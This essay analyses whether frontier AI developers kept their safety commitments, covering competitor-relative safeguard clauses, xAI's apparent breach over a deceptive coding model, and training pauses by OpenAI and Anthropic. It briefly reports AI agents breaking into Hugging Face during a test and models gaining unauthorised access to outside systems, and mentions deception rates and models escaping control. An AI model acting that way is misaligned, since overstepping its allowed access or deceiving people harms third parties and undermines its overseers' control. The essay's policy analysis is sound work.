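Like Anthropic, other companies have made their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly judged their models' risk relative to competitors' models.

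OpenAI has one of the most detailed clauses, which allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI added this clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that until then, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

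A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model", so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold if an equally dangerous one is already available. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

This makes some sense, because if a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company prevents little by refusing to explain it. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards well enough to know when this applies. They also point out that some harms grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and that a criminal may be able to combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

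The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a second roughly doubles it. If six companies each released one, and the risks were independent, the total chance of a disaster would be nearly 6%, though each company could truthfully say it had added only about one percentage point.

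A developer can use these clauses without having a grievance, because a rival's conduct triggers them. People in the race experiment behaved similarly, tending to choose the unsafe option after their rival had. But the clauses give aggrieved outsiders indirect influence. Suppose a Chinese lab that can't get chips publishes the weights of a very capable model with few safeguards. The lab would have broken no promise, and OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards without breaking one either, because it could easily stay "more protective" than a model with so few.

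### Promises that companies may have broken

xAI is the clearest case of an apparent breach. At the Seoul summit it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version followed six months late. The fuller version barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog called the Midas Project, reports that xAI considered the limit irrelevant to a model designed for coding. That defence is weak, because a coding model that acts on its own may have more opportunities to do harm by deceiving people.

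The cases against OpenAI and Google are more open to dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. That month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google first said an older model's evaluation applied, and later said it had run further tests.

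Mistral and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, made the same promise in Seoul as xAI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. Chinese labs generally haven't joined agreements with American ones, so Z.ai is a rare case of a developer with both a severe grievance and a shared promise to break. The United States had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, about a month before the deadline. Z.ai missed that deadline, but so did Mistral, whose main complaint was about European regulation, so Z.ai's failure is not strong evidence that exclusion makes developers defect.

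### Labs that slowed down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

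OpenAI kept a safety commitment when it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Its framework required it to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring a model's work takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work itself.

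The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The company had reasons for caution besides its promise. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and the head of one safety non-profit told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework it had just followed.

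Anthropic argued in August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. But its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

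Anthropic went further on 30 November, without a new incident to prompt it. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called this "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

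The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. Research continues while the training run is delayed, so the run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. The group expected a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its research. If Anthropic kept up this practice, the full automation of AI research could be delayed by about two weeks.

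The two figures are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks of sales from a better model while hardly delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. The commercial cost matters more for judging whether Anthropic will make sacrifices, and it was probably large. But Anthropic could afford it, having sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and was lobbying for laws that would slow its competitors too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it. Still, Anthropic held back even though it was in a bitter dispute with the defence department throughout.

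### Eight developers compared

To avoid circular reasoning, the grievances below are ones that each company or its leaders voiced before the main conduct in the last column. For example, DeepSeek's founder said in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The distances from the frontier are rough estimates for mid-2026.

| Developer | Main grievance beforehand | Distance from the frontier | Safety commitments made | Kept or weakened |
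|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A plan to block state AI laws (2025) | At the frontier | White House 2023, Seoul, own framework | Dropped its pause pledge, kept existing safeguards, delayed a model |
| OpenAI | EU rules it might not be able to meet (2023) | At the frontier | White House 2023, Seoul, own framework | Weakened its pause pledge, disputed breach in 2026, slowed Astra |
| Google DeepMind | No prominent complaint | At or near the frontier | White House 2023, Seoul, own framework | Weakened its pause pledge, disputed breach in 2026 |
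| Meta | Unpredictable EU regulation (2024) | Behind, with plenty of compute | White House 2023, Seoul, own framework | Published its framework on time, later weakened its pause pledge |
| xAI | EU copyright rules (July 2025) | Behind, with plenty of compute | Seoul, own framework | Framework six months late, apparent breach in August 2025 |
| Mistral | EU rules for general-purpose models (2023) | Far behind | Seoul, EU code | No full framework published |
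| Z.ai | US trade blacklist (January 2025) | Months behind | Seoul | No framework published |
| DeepSeek | US chip controls (July 2024) | Months behind | A Chinese industry pledge, but not Seoul | No framework published, little evidence on the pledge |

The table gives little support to the idea that aggrieved developers are more likely to break promises. All seven of the listed developers that joined the Seoul commitments have since weakened, missed or allegedly broken a commitment. xAI's framework was already overdue when the company made the complaint in the table, so that grievance can't explain the delay. Severe exclusion is associated with making fewer promises. DeepSeek stayed out of the Seoul commitments, but so did many developers that faced no chip controls, and Meta later refused to sign the EU code despite its wealth.

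Some excluded developers do take safety precautions. Moonshot, for example, which the index doesn't cover, left cyberattack material out of its training data although no agreement required it.

A sample of eight developers is too small to reveal anything but a very strong pattern. Suppose four had serious grievances and four didn't, and three of the first group and one of the second broke a promise. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 24% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and watch what it does with its own. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, so it has had far more opportunities to weaken a promise than a company with one version or none.

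### Competition, leadership, money and enforcement

Competition explains the revisions best. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its own, and several other companies wrote it into their frameworks. But all eight developers face fierce competition, so it can't easily explain why some behave so much worse than others.

Leadership may explain part of that difference. Meta and xAI both trailed the top developers and had plenty of compute, but between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose while xAI's fell to an F. Meta published a more detailed framework in that period, while xAI, which had answered the Future of Life Institute's earlier surveys, ignored the latest one. These look like choices by management. Executives' public statements are a poor guide to such choices, since the institute found that reassuring messages from the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match their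 companies' conduct.

Money is also a factor, because small developers can't easily pay for large safety teams. That may be why Mistral and Z.ai published so little, though a basic framework costs almost nothing compared with training a model. xAI doesn't have this excuse because it is not short of money.

Weak enforcement makes it easier for developers to weaken or break their safety commitments. The 2023 White House commitments had no system for checking whether companies kept them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August pace.

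Tougher penalties might not help much if companies can still write their own promises. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Zhu found that Anthropic had since revised it and withdrawn the earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the company's published list of changes. As in Barrett's models of treaties, developers may respond to stronger enforcement by promising less. To keep promises meaningful, regulators would have to set their minimum content as well as the fines for breaking them.
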